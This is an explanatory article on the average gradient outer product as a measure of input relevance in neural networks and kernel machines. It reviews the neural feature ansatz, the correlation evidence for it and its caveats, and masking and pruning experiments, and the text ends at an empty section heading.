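# The average gradient outer product as a measure of feature relevance in neural networks

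## What the average gradient outer product measures

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is a matrix that measures how strongly a model's output responds, on average over a set of data, to small changes in single inputs and in combinations of inputs. Any differentiable model has one, including a neural network or a formula for the motion of a piston. Statisticians have used versions of it since the 1990s to find the few variables on which a quantity depends. *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks* (Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Parthe Pandit and Mikhail Belkin, *Science*, March 2024) brought it to a wide audience in deep learning.

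A neural network has many adjustable weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit the data. No one specifies which patterns in the data, or features, the network should use. The *Science* paper proposed the AGOP as the mathematical mechanism by which networks learn to select them. UC San Diego's notice of the paper, *How do neural networks learn?*, says more modestly that the mechanism explains at least some of how networks pay selective attention. Judging between these two claims requires knowing what the matrix contains.

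### From the gradient to the matrix

For a model f that turns d input numbers into one output, the partial derivative with respect to an input is the slope of f as that input changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of all d slopes at the point x, and it generally changes from point to point. A model with several outputs, such as a classifier with a score for each class, has one gradient per output. These gradients form the rows of the Jacobian matrix J(x), which has one column per input.

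The outer product of a vector with itself is the table of all products of its entries, taken two at a time. For (2, 3) the table has 4 and 9 on the diagonal and 6 in the other two corners. The AGOP is the average of such tables over n data points x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾:

G = (1/n) Σᵢ J(x⁽ⁱ⁾)ᵀ J(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

The raised T means that rows and columns are swapped. With one output, J is the gradient written as a row, and JᵀJ is the gradient's outer product with itself. With several outputs, JᵀJ is the sum of these outer products, so an input counts as influential if changing it changes any output. G always has d rows and d columns. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, write the Jacobian with inputs as rows, so the T goes on the other factor, but G is the same.

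### Reading the entries

Let f = x₁² + 3x₂, and let the model also receive a third input, x₃, that it never uses. The gradient is (2x₁, 3, 0). Suppose the data consist of one point with x₁ = −1 and one with x₁ = 1, so that the gradients are (−2, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 0). The product of the slopes for x₁ and x₂ is −6 at one point and 6 at the other, which averages to zero. The result is

G = diag(4, 9, 0),

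a matrix with 4, 9 and 0 down the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each diagonal entry is the mean squared slope for one input, and the unused input scores 0. Averaging the gradients themselves would have given (0, 3, 0), and x₁ would have looked as useless as x₃, because its slopes of −2 and 2 cancel. Squaring before averaging prevents this.

Engineers who rank the inputs of a simulation call these diagonal scores "derivative-based global sensitivity measures", as Constantine and Diaz (2015) point out in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) uses the same diagonal as a map of the pixels an image classifier relies on.

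The diagonal of G can be misleading when a model uses inputs in combination. Let f = (x₁ + x₂)², with data on which x₁ + x₂ is either 1 or −1. The gradient is (2, 2) or (−2, −2), and in both cases every entry of the outer product is 4, so every entry of G is 4. For x₁² + x₂² on the four points where each input is 1 or −1, G = diag(4, 4). The two diagonals are identical, but raising x₁ slightly and lowering x₂ by the same amount changes the second function and not the first, which depends only on the sum.

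The slope of f along a direction v, a vector of length 1, is ∇f · v, and the average of its square is vᵀGv. *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct* (Trivedi, Wang and colleagues, 2014) uses this identity to explain why the matrix is useful. For (x₁ + x₂)², the average squared slope is positive along (1, 1)/√2 and zero along (1, −1)/√2. These two directions are the eigenvectors of G, which multiplication by G scales without turning, and the average squared slopes are the corresponding eigenvalues, the factors by which G scales them. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) proves that each eigenvalue is always the mean squared slope along its eigenvector. The top eigenvector is therefore the direction in which small changes move the output most, as measured by mean squared slope. For x₁² + x₂², the two eigenvalues are equal,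 so there is no unique top eigenvector.

Ranking inputs one at a time can be misleading when a function depends on a combination of them. Constantine and colleagues give the example exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), which depends only on the single number 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂. The top eigenvector points along (0.7, 0.3), matching this combination, while a standard variance-based score gives 0.19 to x₁ and 0.04 to x₂ and might lead an engineer to drop x₂. Trivedi and colleagues compared per-input weights with the full matrix on simulated data with 50 inputs of steadily declining influence. They used each to redefine the distance between data points, then predicted each outcome from nearby points. Both gave better predictions than ordinary distance. After a random rotation of the inputs, the per-input weights became much less useful, while the full matrix worked about as well as before.

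*K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) describes the off-diagonal entry for inputs u and v as the average similarity between the gradients for u and for v. A positive entry means the two gradients tend to have the same sign at the same data points, and a negative entry means they tend to have opposite signs. This kind of joint effect is different from an interaction, such as the model multiplying the inputs. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ has an off-diagonal entry of 1 even though it involves no interaction. The function x₁x₂ is pure interaction, but its gradient is (x₂, x₁), so its off-diagonal entry is 0 when the inputs are independent and average zero.

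*Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) gives a larger example of the same effect. Five independent standard normal inputs form a ring, and the function sums the products of neighbouring pairs. The slope for each input is the sum of its two neighbours, so every diagonal entry is 2. Adjacent inputs share no neighbour, so their entry is 0 even though the function multiplies them. Inputs two steps apart share one neighbour, so their entry is 1. Any additional inputs that the function ignores have rows and columns of zeros.

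The trace of G, written tr G, is the sum of its diagonal entries. It equals both the sum of the eigenvalues and the average squared size of the Jacobian, so it measures total sensitivity. It is 13 for x₁² + 3x₂ in the example above and 8 for (x₁ + x₂)². The trace does not show which directions produce the total.

All of these numbers depend on how the inputs are scaled. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres divides its slope by 100 and its diagonal entry by 10,000. Constantine and Diaz first rescale every input to the range from −1 to 1, but they stress that the original ranges are still part of the model. In their study of a piston's cycle time, ambient temperature scores zero to four decimal places, but they let it vary only between 290 and 296 kelvin. Slopes are also local. A staircase-shaped function is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients may all be zero even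 if the steps are large. Constantine and colleagues give the step function in many dimensions as an extreme case that simple gradient sampling may not handle.

### The matrix inside a network

In a fully connected network, each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Each row of W holds the weights of one unit. Nothing obliges us to take derivatives with respect to the original data. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, the preprint behind the *Science* paper, cut the network open at layer ℓ. They write hℓ(x) for the vector that enters the layer when the network processes x, and fℓ for the rest of the network, from that layer to the output. The layerwise AGOP is

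Gℓ = (1/n) Σᵢ Jℓ(hℓ(x⁽ⁱ⁾))ᵀ Jℓ(hℓ(x⁽ⁱ⁾)),

where Jℓ is the Jacobian of fℓ. At the first layer this is the ordinary AGOP. Deeper in the network, the rows and columns stand for hidden units, which have no names like "pixel 40", and directions are usually harder to interpret.

The same preprint defines the neural feature matrix (NFM) of a layer as WᵀW. For a direction v, the number vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv, so the NFM shows how much the layer amplifies each direction of its input. Gℓ shows how much the final output responds to each of those directions. The two matrices have the same size, so they can be compared entry by entry. The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that, after training, the NFM is proportional to Gℓ or to a power of Gℓ.

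The definitions of the AGOP and the NFM don't guarantee that the two matrices match. The AGOP at the input depends only on the function a network computes, while the NFM depends on how the network computes it. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies small two-layer networks that learn a linear function. With four or more hidden units, infinitely many weight settings fit the function exactly, including some in which hidden units point away from the only direction the function depends on. These networks all have the same AGOP, but their NFMs differ. If the two matrices match in practice, training must have caused the match.

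The AGOP also exists for models without layers. Kernel regression, the most important of these for what follows, predicts by similarity. A kernel k(x, z) is a function that scores how alike two inputs are; the Laplace kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖) with γ a positive constant, equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points,

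f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, x⁽ⁱ⁾),

and solving a system of linear equations gives the weights αᵢ for which the predictions reproduce the training labels: α = K⁻¹y, where K is the table of similarities between training points and y the list of labels. (Older statistical work, including that of Trivedi and colleagues, uses the same name for a plain weighted average of nearby labels.) An ordinary kernel treats every input alike, so a column of pure noise affects the similarities as much as the column that matters. The fitted function still has slopes, however, and they form an AGOP. Radhakrishnan and colleagues feed that matrix back into the kernel's measure of distance and fit again, which is the idea of the recursive feature machine.

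### Ancestry in statistics

Statisticians came to the matrix from a different problem, that of estimating an unknown function from noisy observations when they suspect it depends on only a few combinations of its many inputs. The expected gradient outer product (EGOP) is the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ for that true function over the whole distribution of the data. The AGOP replaces the true function with a fitted model and the distribution with a finite sample. Beaglehole and colleagues state that once a network has learned enough about its target, its AGOP at the input approximates the target's EGOP. If a model fits badly, its AGOP may not approximate the EGOP, because it also reflects the model's errors.

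Supervised dimension reduction is the search for the few combinations of inputs that matter. In a multi-index model, f(x) = g(Ux), where U is a matrix that condenses the d inputs into a few numbers. By the chain rule, every gradient of f is a combination of the rows of U, so the gradients all lie in the subspace those rows span, as do the eigenvectors of the EGOP with non-zero eigenvalues. Hristache, Juditsky and colleagues (2001), in *Structure Adaptive Approach for Dimension Reduction*, define the average of gradient outer products over the data points and interpret its eigenvectors and eigenvalues just as deep learning researchers now do. They credit the statistician Samarov (1993) with observing that the first eigenvector is the direction in which the function varies most. Samarov called the matrix an average derivative functional, according to *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode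 solar cell model* (2014).

The gradient has to be estimated from data. One can do this by fitting a flat surface to the data around each point, but in high dimensions data are sparse, so a neighbourhood has to be very wide to contain enough points. Hristache and colleagues addressed this with an iterative method that starts with round neighbourhoods and a rough estimate of the relevant directions. It then narrows the neighbourhoods along those directions, stretches them along the others, where the function hardly changes, and estimates the gradients again. Recursive feature machines follow a similar loop with a different predictor, and the 2022 preprint acknowledges the resemblance.

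Engineers arrived at the same matrix in work on active subspaces, a term from Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis. They can often compute the gradients of a simulation directly, and they use the top eigenvectors to replace dozens of design parameters with one or two. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists multi-index, multi-ridge and low effective dimensionality among the names for functions that vary along only a few input directions. Trivedi and Wang (2020), in *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct*, extended the statistical version from one output to many classes. The matrix was well known before 2022, and the new claim was that training builds it into the weights of neural networks.

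### Parameters and causes

Some papers use nearly the same name for a different matrix. In *Faster Adaptive Optimization via Expected Gradient Outer Product Reparameterization*, DePavia, Cruzado and colleagues (2026) differentiate the training loss with respect to the model's parameters and average over randomly drawn parameter settings. The eigenvectors of their matrix are directions in weight space, and they rotate the weight coordinates to align with these directions so that optimisers such as Adam converge faster. The AGOP holds the parameters fixed and differentiates with respect to the input, or to a layer's input, so a large entry concerns the data that go into the model and doesn't indicate which weights to adjust.

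Relevance to a model also differs from relevance in the world. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite networks that recognised plasters by the fingers they were on, and others that used a surgeon's ink marks on the skin as evidence that a lesion was malignant. The AGOP of such a network would correctly give the ink a high score, since changing those pixels changes the prediction, even though ink does not cause cancer. Conversely, a symptom that matters a great deal to the patient scores zero if the model's prediction does not depend on it.

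## Correlation between the AGOP and the weights of trained networks

The neural feature ansatz, which relates a trained layer's NFM to its AGOP, can be written for layer ℓ as

WℓᵀWℓ ∝ (Gℓ)ˢ

where s is a positive power and ∝ means equal up to a constant factor. When s = 1, the squared amplification that the layer gives to each direction of its input is proportional to the mean squared slope of the output along that direction. Other powers keep the eigenvectors of Gℓ and raise its eigenvalues to the power s. With s = 1/2, an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is 100 times another's receives only ten times the squared amplification.

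Researchers have not settled on one value of the power s. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) allows any positive value. Mallinar and colleagues restrict s to values between 0 and 1 and use 1/2, following earlier results.

In practice the two sides are never exactly proportional, so researchers measure how close they come. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) treats each matrix as a list of its entries and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when the matrices are proportional. Other experiments use the Pearson correlation, which first subtracts the mean from each list. The lowest possible cosine between an NFM and an AGOP is 0, because neither matrix gives any direction a negative value.

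If each matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue, the cosine score is the squared cosine of the angle between the two matrices' top eigenvectors. In that case, a score of 0.97 means the eigenvectors are about 10 degrees apart, and a score of 0.60 means they are about 39 degrees apart.

### How the claim grew

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues first stated the ansatz in December 2022, in *Feature learning in neural networks and kernel machines that recursively learn features*, but more loosely than the equation above. They wrote that the NFM of a network's first layer and the AGOP "capture similar sets of features". Their main evidence was indirect. They compared the NFM with the AGOP of a kernel machine fitted to the same data, an early recursive feature machine, and found nearly identical top eigenvectors. They also suggested that only the first layer of a fully connected network learns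 features relevant for prediction.

By May 2023 they had revised the preprint and retitled it *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, the title used in the previous section. They extended the ansatz to every layer and now proposed proportionality, with s = 1. They also tested it directly by comparing each layer's NFM with the network's own AGOP.

In under two years, the claim grew from one layer of one kind of network to neural networks in general. The same four researchers extended the ansatz to image networks in September 2023. In the abstract of the *Science* paper, published on 29 March 2024, Radhakrishnan and colleagues state that the AGOP captured features in transformer-based language models and in recurrent, convolutional and fully connected networks. That October, in *How do neural networks learn features from data?*, a lecture at the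 mathematics institute IPAM, Radhakrishnan (2024) called the AGOP "a unifying mechanism".

### Tables and faces

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses in CelebA, a collection of labeled celebrity portraits. They froze the first layer of one network at its random starting weights and trained the first layer of the other. The frozen layer's NFM can't contain anything about glasses, whatever the later layers learn. The trained layer's NFM highlights the part of the face where glasses sit. This shows that training puts task-specific information into the first layer, but testing the ansatz requires comparing the NFM with the AGOP.

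The main comparison covers 121 classification tasks with tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements. For each task, the researchers trained a fully connected network for 500 passes through the data. The network had five hidden layers of 1,024 units and used ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. The researchers then computed the correlation between the NFM and the AGOP in each layer, and the median across tasks was above 0.85.

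The preprint gives a correlation for every layer of the networks trained on the image tasks. These networks also had five hidden layers, but with only 64 units each. Five of the six tasks come from CelebA, and the sixth is to read house numbers in the SVHN dataset.

| Layer | Smiling | Glasses | Rosy cheeks | Five o'clock shadow | Necktie | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.952 |
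| 2 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.958 | 0.920 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.694 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.943 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.732 | 0.777 | 0.923 | 0.901 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.817 | 0.595 |

In the first layer, the correlations for the face tasks range from 0.970 to 0.998. Deeper layers are less regular. The correlation for the glasses network drops to 0.694 in the third layer and recovers to 0.993 in the fifth, while the correlation for the SVHN network declines with each layer. The ansatz therefore looks almost exact in the first layer, but not in every deeper layer.

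The researchers also report the correlation between each layer's NFM before and after training. This matters because, if training had left the pattern of the weights mostly unchanged, a match with the AGOP could be an accident of the random initialization. The before-and-after correlation is below 0.01 in the first layer on all six tasks, and between 0.14 and 0.43 in the other layers. Training therefore produced most of the structure that the AGOP matches. The comparison doesn't show why training produced that structure, or how well an unrelated AGOP would have correlated with the trained NFM.

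Sparsity is another possible source of agreement. Most pixels in a portrait matter little for any one attribute, so two feature matrices might correlate just because both are mostly close to zero. In the 2022 version, the researchers checked this by comparing the diagonals of feature matrices for different tasks, and found that the matrices are specific to their tasks. The diagonals for glasses and moustaches had a correlation of only 0.110, compared with more than 0.8 between a network and a kernel machine trained on the same task.

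### Patches and tokens

The fully connected version of the ansatz doesn't transfer directly to a convolutional network. A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters at every position in the image. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, whereas a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. The ordinary AGOP at the input would have 150,528 rows and the NFM only 27, so the two matrices could not be compared.

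Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) solve this in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* by differentiating with respect to patches. They write the network as a function of all the patches the filters are applied to. They then take the gradient of the output with respect to the values in each patch, form its outer product with itself, and sum the results over all positions and images. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the same pixel occurs in several of them, and the method treats each occurrence as a separate variable. The resulting matrix has 27 rows, like the NFM of the stacked filters. It shows which patterns within a patch affect the output, but not where in the image they occur, because it is summed over positions.

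Their convolutional ansatz states that, after at least one pass of gradient descent through the data, the NFM of the filters is proportional to this patch-based AGOP. They tested it on AlexNet and all the VGG and ResNet models in the PyTorch library, already trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Most correlations exceeded 0.9, including those for every layer of AlexNet and VGG13. To save computation, they measured only the first convolution in each block of the ResNets (50 blocks in the deepest model). The correlations were lower in ResNets with random weights than in trained ones.

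These are among the strongest correlational results, because the researchers did not train the models and so could not choose a starting point or training method that favoured the ansatz. The models also contain many complications that the theory leaves out, such as skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, and batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training.

SimpleNet, a compact convolutional network, gave consistently high correlations on five datasets, although its test accuracy ranged from 51.5% on a reduced-size ImageNet to 97.0% on German traffic signs. In shallow networks trained on ten datasets, larger patches lowered the correlation slightly, while max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region, raised it. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that successful image networks tend to use small patches and max pooling. This is suggestive,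 but two design choices are too few to show that a higher correlation improves a network.

They also applied each matrix to every patch of a photograph and recorded the size of the result. In VGG11, both matrices emphasised objects and their edges. From this, and from similar filters in kernel machines, they conclude that the AGOP is the mathematical origin of edge detectors in convolutional networks. This conclusion depends heavily on the kernel experiments, because the resemblance in VGG11 alone would not justify the word "origin".

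Attention layers, the characteristic part of a transformer, raise the same issue as convolutions because each one multiplies the vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) by the same query, key and value matrices. These matrices determine which other tokens the layer draws on and what it takes from them. As with convolutions, researchers differentiate with respect to the vector at each token position and average over positions. In 2024 Beaglehole and colleagues tracked the correlation between the AGOP and the weights while training a small GPT-style model on Shakespeare. They measured the query, key and value matrices of each block separately and deliberately started from large random weights, a hard case for the ansatz. The correlation was weaker for the full weights than for the changes training had made to them, especially early in training and in the deeper layers.

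### How much of the match is automatic

Part of any such correlation follows from the chain rule. A layer's input h affects the output only through the product Wh, the list of values that the hidden units receive. The Jacobian with respect to h is therefore the Jacobian with respect to Wh, multiplied by W. Substituting this into the definition of the AGOP gives

G = WᵀKW,

where K is the AGOP with respect to Wh. The NFM is WᵀW, so the two matrices differ only by the K in the middle. If W maps some direction to zero, that direction scores zero in both matrices, whatever the network has learned. If K is proportional to the identity matrix, the two match exactly.

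The score can be high even when the ansatz is false, as a small example shows. Suppose two hidden units each read one input, the first with weight 2 and the second with weight 1, so that the NFM is diag(4, 1). Let the output depend more on the second unit, with K = diag(1, 4). Then G = diag(4, 4). The two inputs are equally influential according to the AGOP, but the layer amplifies the first input four times as much as the second in squared length. No power of G is proportional to the NFM, so the ansatz does not hold. The cosine score is still 0.86, and the Pearson correlation is 0.76.

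Beaglehole and colleagues measured the automatic part of the correlation in a network trained on the ring task from the previous section, which has five relevant inputs. The first layer had a cosine score of 0.93. They then replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, which removes any learned relation between K and W. The score fell to 0.53, and the pattern of the five relevant inputs became hard to see. An experiment on CelebA gave the same result.

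On this task, then, a network in which K and W were unrelated would still have a correlation of about 0.5, so the rise from 0.53 to 0.93 is what needs explaining. The baseline will differ between layers and tasks because it depends on the eigenvalues of K and the shape of W. Without a similar control for the fifth layer of the SVHN network, for example, it is unclear whether 0.595 indicates any learned alignment. Correlations of 0.99 are stronger evidence, although a layer whose K happened to be close to the identity would produce them without any alignment.

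### Starting weights, width and the power

The preprint's experiments on fully connected networks had favourable starting conditions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues drew the first layer's starting weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0001 for the tabular tasks and 0.000001 for the image tasks. They also subtracted the starting weights from the final ones before computing the NFM.

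To see why this matters, write the final weights as W = W₀ + D, where W₀ is the random start and D is the change during training. Then

WᵀW = DᵀD + DᵀW₀ + W₀ᵀD + W₀ᵀW₀.

Only the first term, DᵀD, does not contain the random initial weights W₀. Subtracting W₀ leaves only this term, so the reported correlations compare the AGOP with DᵀD, although the ansatz concerns WᵀW. The difference is negligible in a first layer that starts near zero, once the weights have grown, but it may not be negligible in a layer with larger initial weights. The correlation then describes what the layer has learned better than it describes the layer as a whole. The subtraction also changes the meaning of the before-and-after control. A low value now means that the learned change does not repeat the initial pattern, but it does not show how large the change was relative to the initial weights.

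To test the effect of the starting scale, the researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 units on the 121 tabular tasks, varying the standard deviation of the first layer's starting weights from 0.1 down to 0.00000001. Smaller starting weights gave higher correlations. The researchers also varied the width of five-layer networks from 64 to 1,024 units, using PyTorch's default starting weights, and found higher correlations in narrower networks. The width result fits existing theory. Under a common way of scaling the starting weights, very wide networks can fit their data while hardly changing their weights, so they behave like kernel machines with a fixed kernel and learn few features for the AGOP to match.

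A third experiment kept the default starting weights and a width of 64 but used four other activation functions: sigmoid, sine, hyperbolic tangent and leaky ReLU. The median correlation stayed above 0.65 in every layer. This bound is lower than the main experiment's 0.85, even though narrow networks should have had an advantage. The two experiments also used different optimisers and activation functions, so the gap can't be attributed to the starting weights alone.

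Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) separated the contribution of the initial weights more cleanly. They replaced W with D and compared DᵀD with DᵀKD, which they call the "centred" comparison. They tracked it in fully connected networks on six image datasets, in VGG-11 and in the Shakespeare model. The centred correlation was consistently higher than the ordinary one and was already close to 1 early in training. In most settings the ordinary correlation caught up by the end of training, as the learned change came to dominate the initial weights.

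Radhakrishnan and colleagues take the effect of initialization as support for their view. Leftover random weights disturb the proportionality and also make the learned features worse, so in their account the ansatz holds best where networks learn features most. This is plausible, but it comes close to making the ansatz true by definition. If a low correlation is taken as a sign that a network has not learned features, no network can be a counterexample. Testing the ansatz therefore requires a measure of feature learning that doesn't involve the AGOP, such as the gain in test accuracy over the same network with its first layer frozen.

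The power s is another free parameter, and the correlation is a poor guide to its value. If the NFM is diag(4, 2, 1) and the AGOP is diag(16, 4, 1), the ansatz holds exactly with s = 1/2, and the cosine score is 1. With the wrong power, s = 1, the score is still 0.96 because the largest entries dominate the calculation. A high score is therefore good evidence that two matrices share their leading directions, but weaker evidence about how much weight each direction receives. Results obtained with different powers are also not directly comparable.

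### From correlation to mechanism

Gradient descent never computes an AGOP. At each step it only moves the weights to reduce the training error. If the AGOP is the mechanism of feature learning, these updates must together amplify the directions to which the output is most sensitive. One would then expect the AGOP to correlate with the weights at the end of training, but one would also expect this if training shaped the weights for some other reason and the AGOP resembled them only because it contains W twice.

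Boix-Adsera and colleagues call the ansatz an educated guess, though one that experiments support. When they trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and on small photographs, a different matrix generally correlated with the NFM more strongly than the AGOP did. They derived this matrix from the conditions that hold when training converges. Because the two matrices are related, both can correlate strongly with the NFM, so a high correlation for one is only weak evidence against the other.

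The correlations show that the pattern in the trained weights is not left over from the random initialization in the networks tested. In the ring task, the pattern also goes well beyond what the chain rule guarantees. Any theory of how these networks learn features has to account for both findings.

Measurements taken during training can provide more evidence about cause and effect. Because G = WᵀKW, the correlation can rise because the weights adapt to K, because K adapts to the weights, or both. Beaglehole and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities and concluded that both matter over the whole of training, but that changes in K do not drive the early rise. During that rise, the weight updates align with the sensitivities that the later layers already have. This matches the order of events that the proposed mechanism requires, at least for the beginning of training.

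## Masking, pruning and attribution tests of relevance

The diagonal entries of the AGOP are mean squared slopes, so they measure how strongly a network's predictions respond to very small changes in each input. It is unclear whether the same ranking of inputs holds for large changes, such as replacing part of a face. A correlation between the AGOP and the weights does not show how predictions respond when the highly ranked inputs change.

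### Lipstick, digits and stars

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on 40,000 CelebA portraits to detect whether a person is wearing lipstick. It classified 90.79% of the test portraits correctly. The largest diagonal entries of the AGOP and of the first layer's NFM belonged to pixels around the eyes rather than the mouth. To check whether the network relied on the eyes, the researchers replaced them in every test portrait, using the AGOP's diagonal to decide which pixels to change. Accuracy fell by 27.22 percentage points. When they instead gave every face the lips of one person, it fell by only 3.66 points. For a recursive feature machine trained on the same task, accuracy fell by 39.06 points with the eyes replaced and 6.02 with the lips replaced.

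People who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too, which may be why the eyes were such a useful clue. The AGOP highlighted a region few people would have guessed, and the edit confirmed that the network depended on it. The lip replacement is also a rough control. Pasting part of one face onto another makes any portrait look slightly unnatural, and the lips test suggests that this alone accounts for a drop of only a few points. A better control would replace an equally large region with low AGOP scores, such as part of the forehead.

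In another experiment, the researchers joined photographs of objects from the CIFAR-10 dataset to handwritten digits from MNIST. Each class of object had its own digit, so a network could classify the joined image from either half. After a network was trained on 50,000 of these images, the diagonal of its first layer's NFM was concentrated on the digit's pixels. The correlation between the NFM and the AGOP was 0.85, lower than for the face tasks in the previous section.

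They also added a small star to the upper left corner of 1,000 photographs, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star pattern measured 7 × 8 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, but both matrices highlighted it and almost nothing else. (Similar images appear in their work on grokking.)

For the digits and stars, the researchers inspected the matrices but did not report changing the test images. Swapping the stars' colours would have been a simple test, because a network that relies on them should then mistake planes for trucks.

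Radhakrishnan and colleagues see these results as a consequence of the ansatz. If training amplifies the features that most influence the output, a network that starts to use a simple feature will rely on it increasingly. This would explain how the network's reliance on the digit grows, but not why it starts with the digit rather than the photograph.

### Keeping 2% of the pixels

If the AGOP identifies the relevant pixels, a network should perform well without the others. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks on several CelebA tasks and ranked the pixel values by the diagonal of the first layer's NFM. They then trained a new network from random weights on only the top 2% of values (553 of 27,648), and accuracy consistently increased.

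The ranking in this experiment comes from the weights, so the result supports the AGOP as a measure of relevance only to the extent that the two matrices agree. The researchers repeated the experiment with recursive feature machines, which use the AGOP itself. On six tasks they kept 1.4% to 3.4% of the pixel values, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points (smiling) to 3.8 points (eyebrows, from 74.36% to 78.11%).

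They connect these results to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller network that can do as well as the full one when trained alone. The connection is loose, since the experiment removes inputs and draws new starting weights. The experiment is closer to variable selection in statistics, where dropping irrelevant inputs often helps because the model can no longer fit their noise.

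Images are also so redundant that a network can lose most pixels and still do well. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour and retrained a ResNet-50 on the result. It still reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% on intact images. They also found that keeping the pixels that various methods ranked highest barely distinguished good rankings from bad ones. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report an increase in accuracy, which is more impressive than a small loss, but they do not report results for a random 2% of the pixels, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the ranking.

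### Limits of masking

Masking without retraining has a different weakness. When Hooker and colleagues replaced the same share of pixels but kept the original network, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Their retraining results showed that much of the information was still there, but the altered images no longer resembled anything in the training data. A large drop in accuracy after masking can therefore come from the images being unfamiliar to the network as well as from the loss of relevant pixels.

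Hooker and colleagues conclude that a fair test must retrain the model after removing inputs. They illustrate this with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs are informative. They ranked the inputs in exactly the wrong order, so they removed the useless ones first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, whereas retrained models kept their accuracy until the informative inputs were being removed.

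Retraining can also miss inputs that the original model used. In their example, all 16 inputs share a strong source of noise, so a model can use the 12 "useless" inputs to estimate the noise and subtract it. The original model probably depended on them, even though a new model could do without them. Retraining tests which information the data contain. For the lipstick network, the relevant question is what the original model uses, which masking tests. A network retrained on portraits without eyes might learn to use the lips and do nearly as well, but the original network would still have relied on the eyes.

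Masking then has to remove information without creating strange images, which some architectures make easier. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) compares ordinary networks with networks trained on images that have missing patches. It finds a large difference in behaviour for convolutional networks but little for vision transformers, which can drop a patch entirely instead of painting it black. The shape of a mask can also reveal the answer, as Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) show in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. A hole shaped like glasses would reveal that the person was wearing them. The CelebA pruning experiment avoids this problem by applying the same mask to every portrait in a task.

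*AICO* (2025), a paper on significance tests for features, suggests taking replacement values from similar examples. The lipstick experiment partly follows this suggestion, because it uses real eyes and lips as replacements instead of grey rectangles. It would follow the suggestion more closely if the donor for each portrait had a similar face.

### From a matrix to a map for each image

The AGOP describes a whole dataset, but people often want to know why a model made one particular prediction. *AGOP as Explanation*, which Raj Kiran Gupta Katakam of the company Credit Karma published in May 2026, turns the diagonal of the AGOP into maps of the relevant pixels. Let gⱼ be the slope of the predicted class's score with respect to pixel value j in the image to be explained, and let Gⱼⱼ be the corresponding diagonal entry of the AGOP. The study defines three variants:

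- Local: |gⱼ|
- Weighted: |gⱼ| · √(Gⱼⱼ / max Gₖₖ), where the maximum is over all pixel values
- Global: Gⱼⱼ

For colour images, the local and weighted variants sum the scores of the three colour channels. The local variant is the ordinary gradient map, which predates the AGOP. The weighted variant reduces the score of any pixel that rarely matters elsewhere in the data, and the global variant gives every image the same map. The matrix differs slightly from the AGOP defined in the first section because it uses only the gradient of the predicted class, not of all outputs.

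Katakam collects the diagonal while the network trains. After the network classifies a batch of images, the program computes the gradient of the predicted class's score for each image, squares every entry and adds the result to a running total. It can skip images the network misclassified. At the end, it divides the total by the number of images counted. The procedure doesn't affect the weight updates and stores only one number per input value, about 600 kilobytes for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

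The total includes gradients from every stage of training, so it is not exactly the AGOP of the finished network. Skipping misclassified images reduces the influence of the early stages, when the network makes most of its mistakes. The maps kept improving until training ended after 100 passes through the data, although accuracy had levelled off after 70 to 85.

Hooker and colleagues found that removing the pixels with the largest gradients reduced the accuracy of retrained networks no more than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help either. Squaring the gradients before averaging them gave far better rankings. The AGOP's diagonal also averages squared gradients, but over different images instead of noisy copies of one.

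### Fixed and moving shapes

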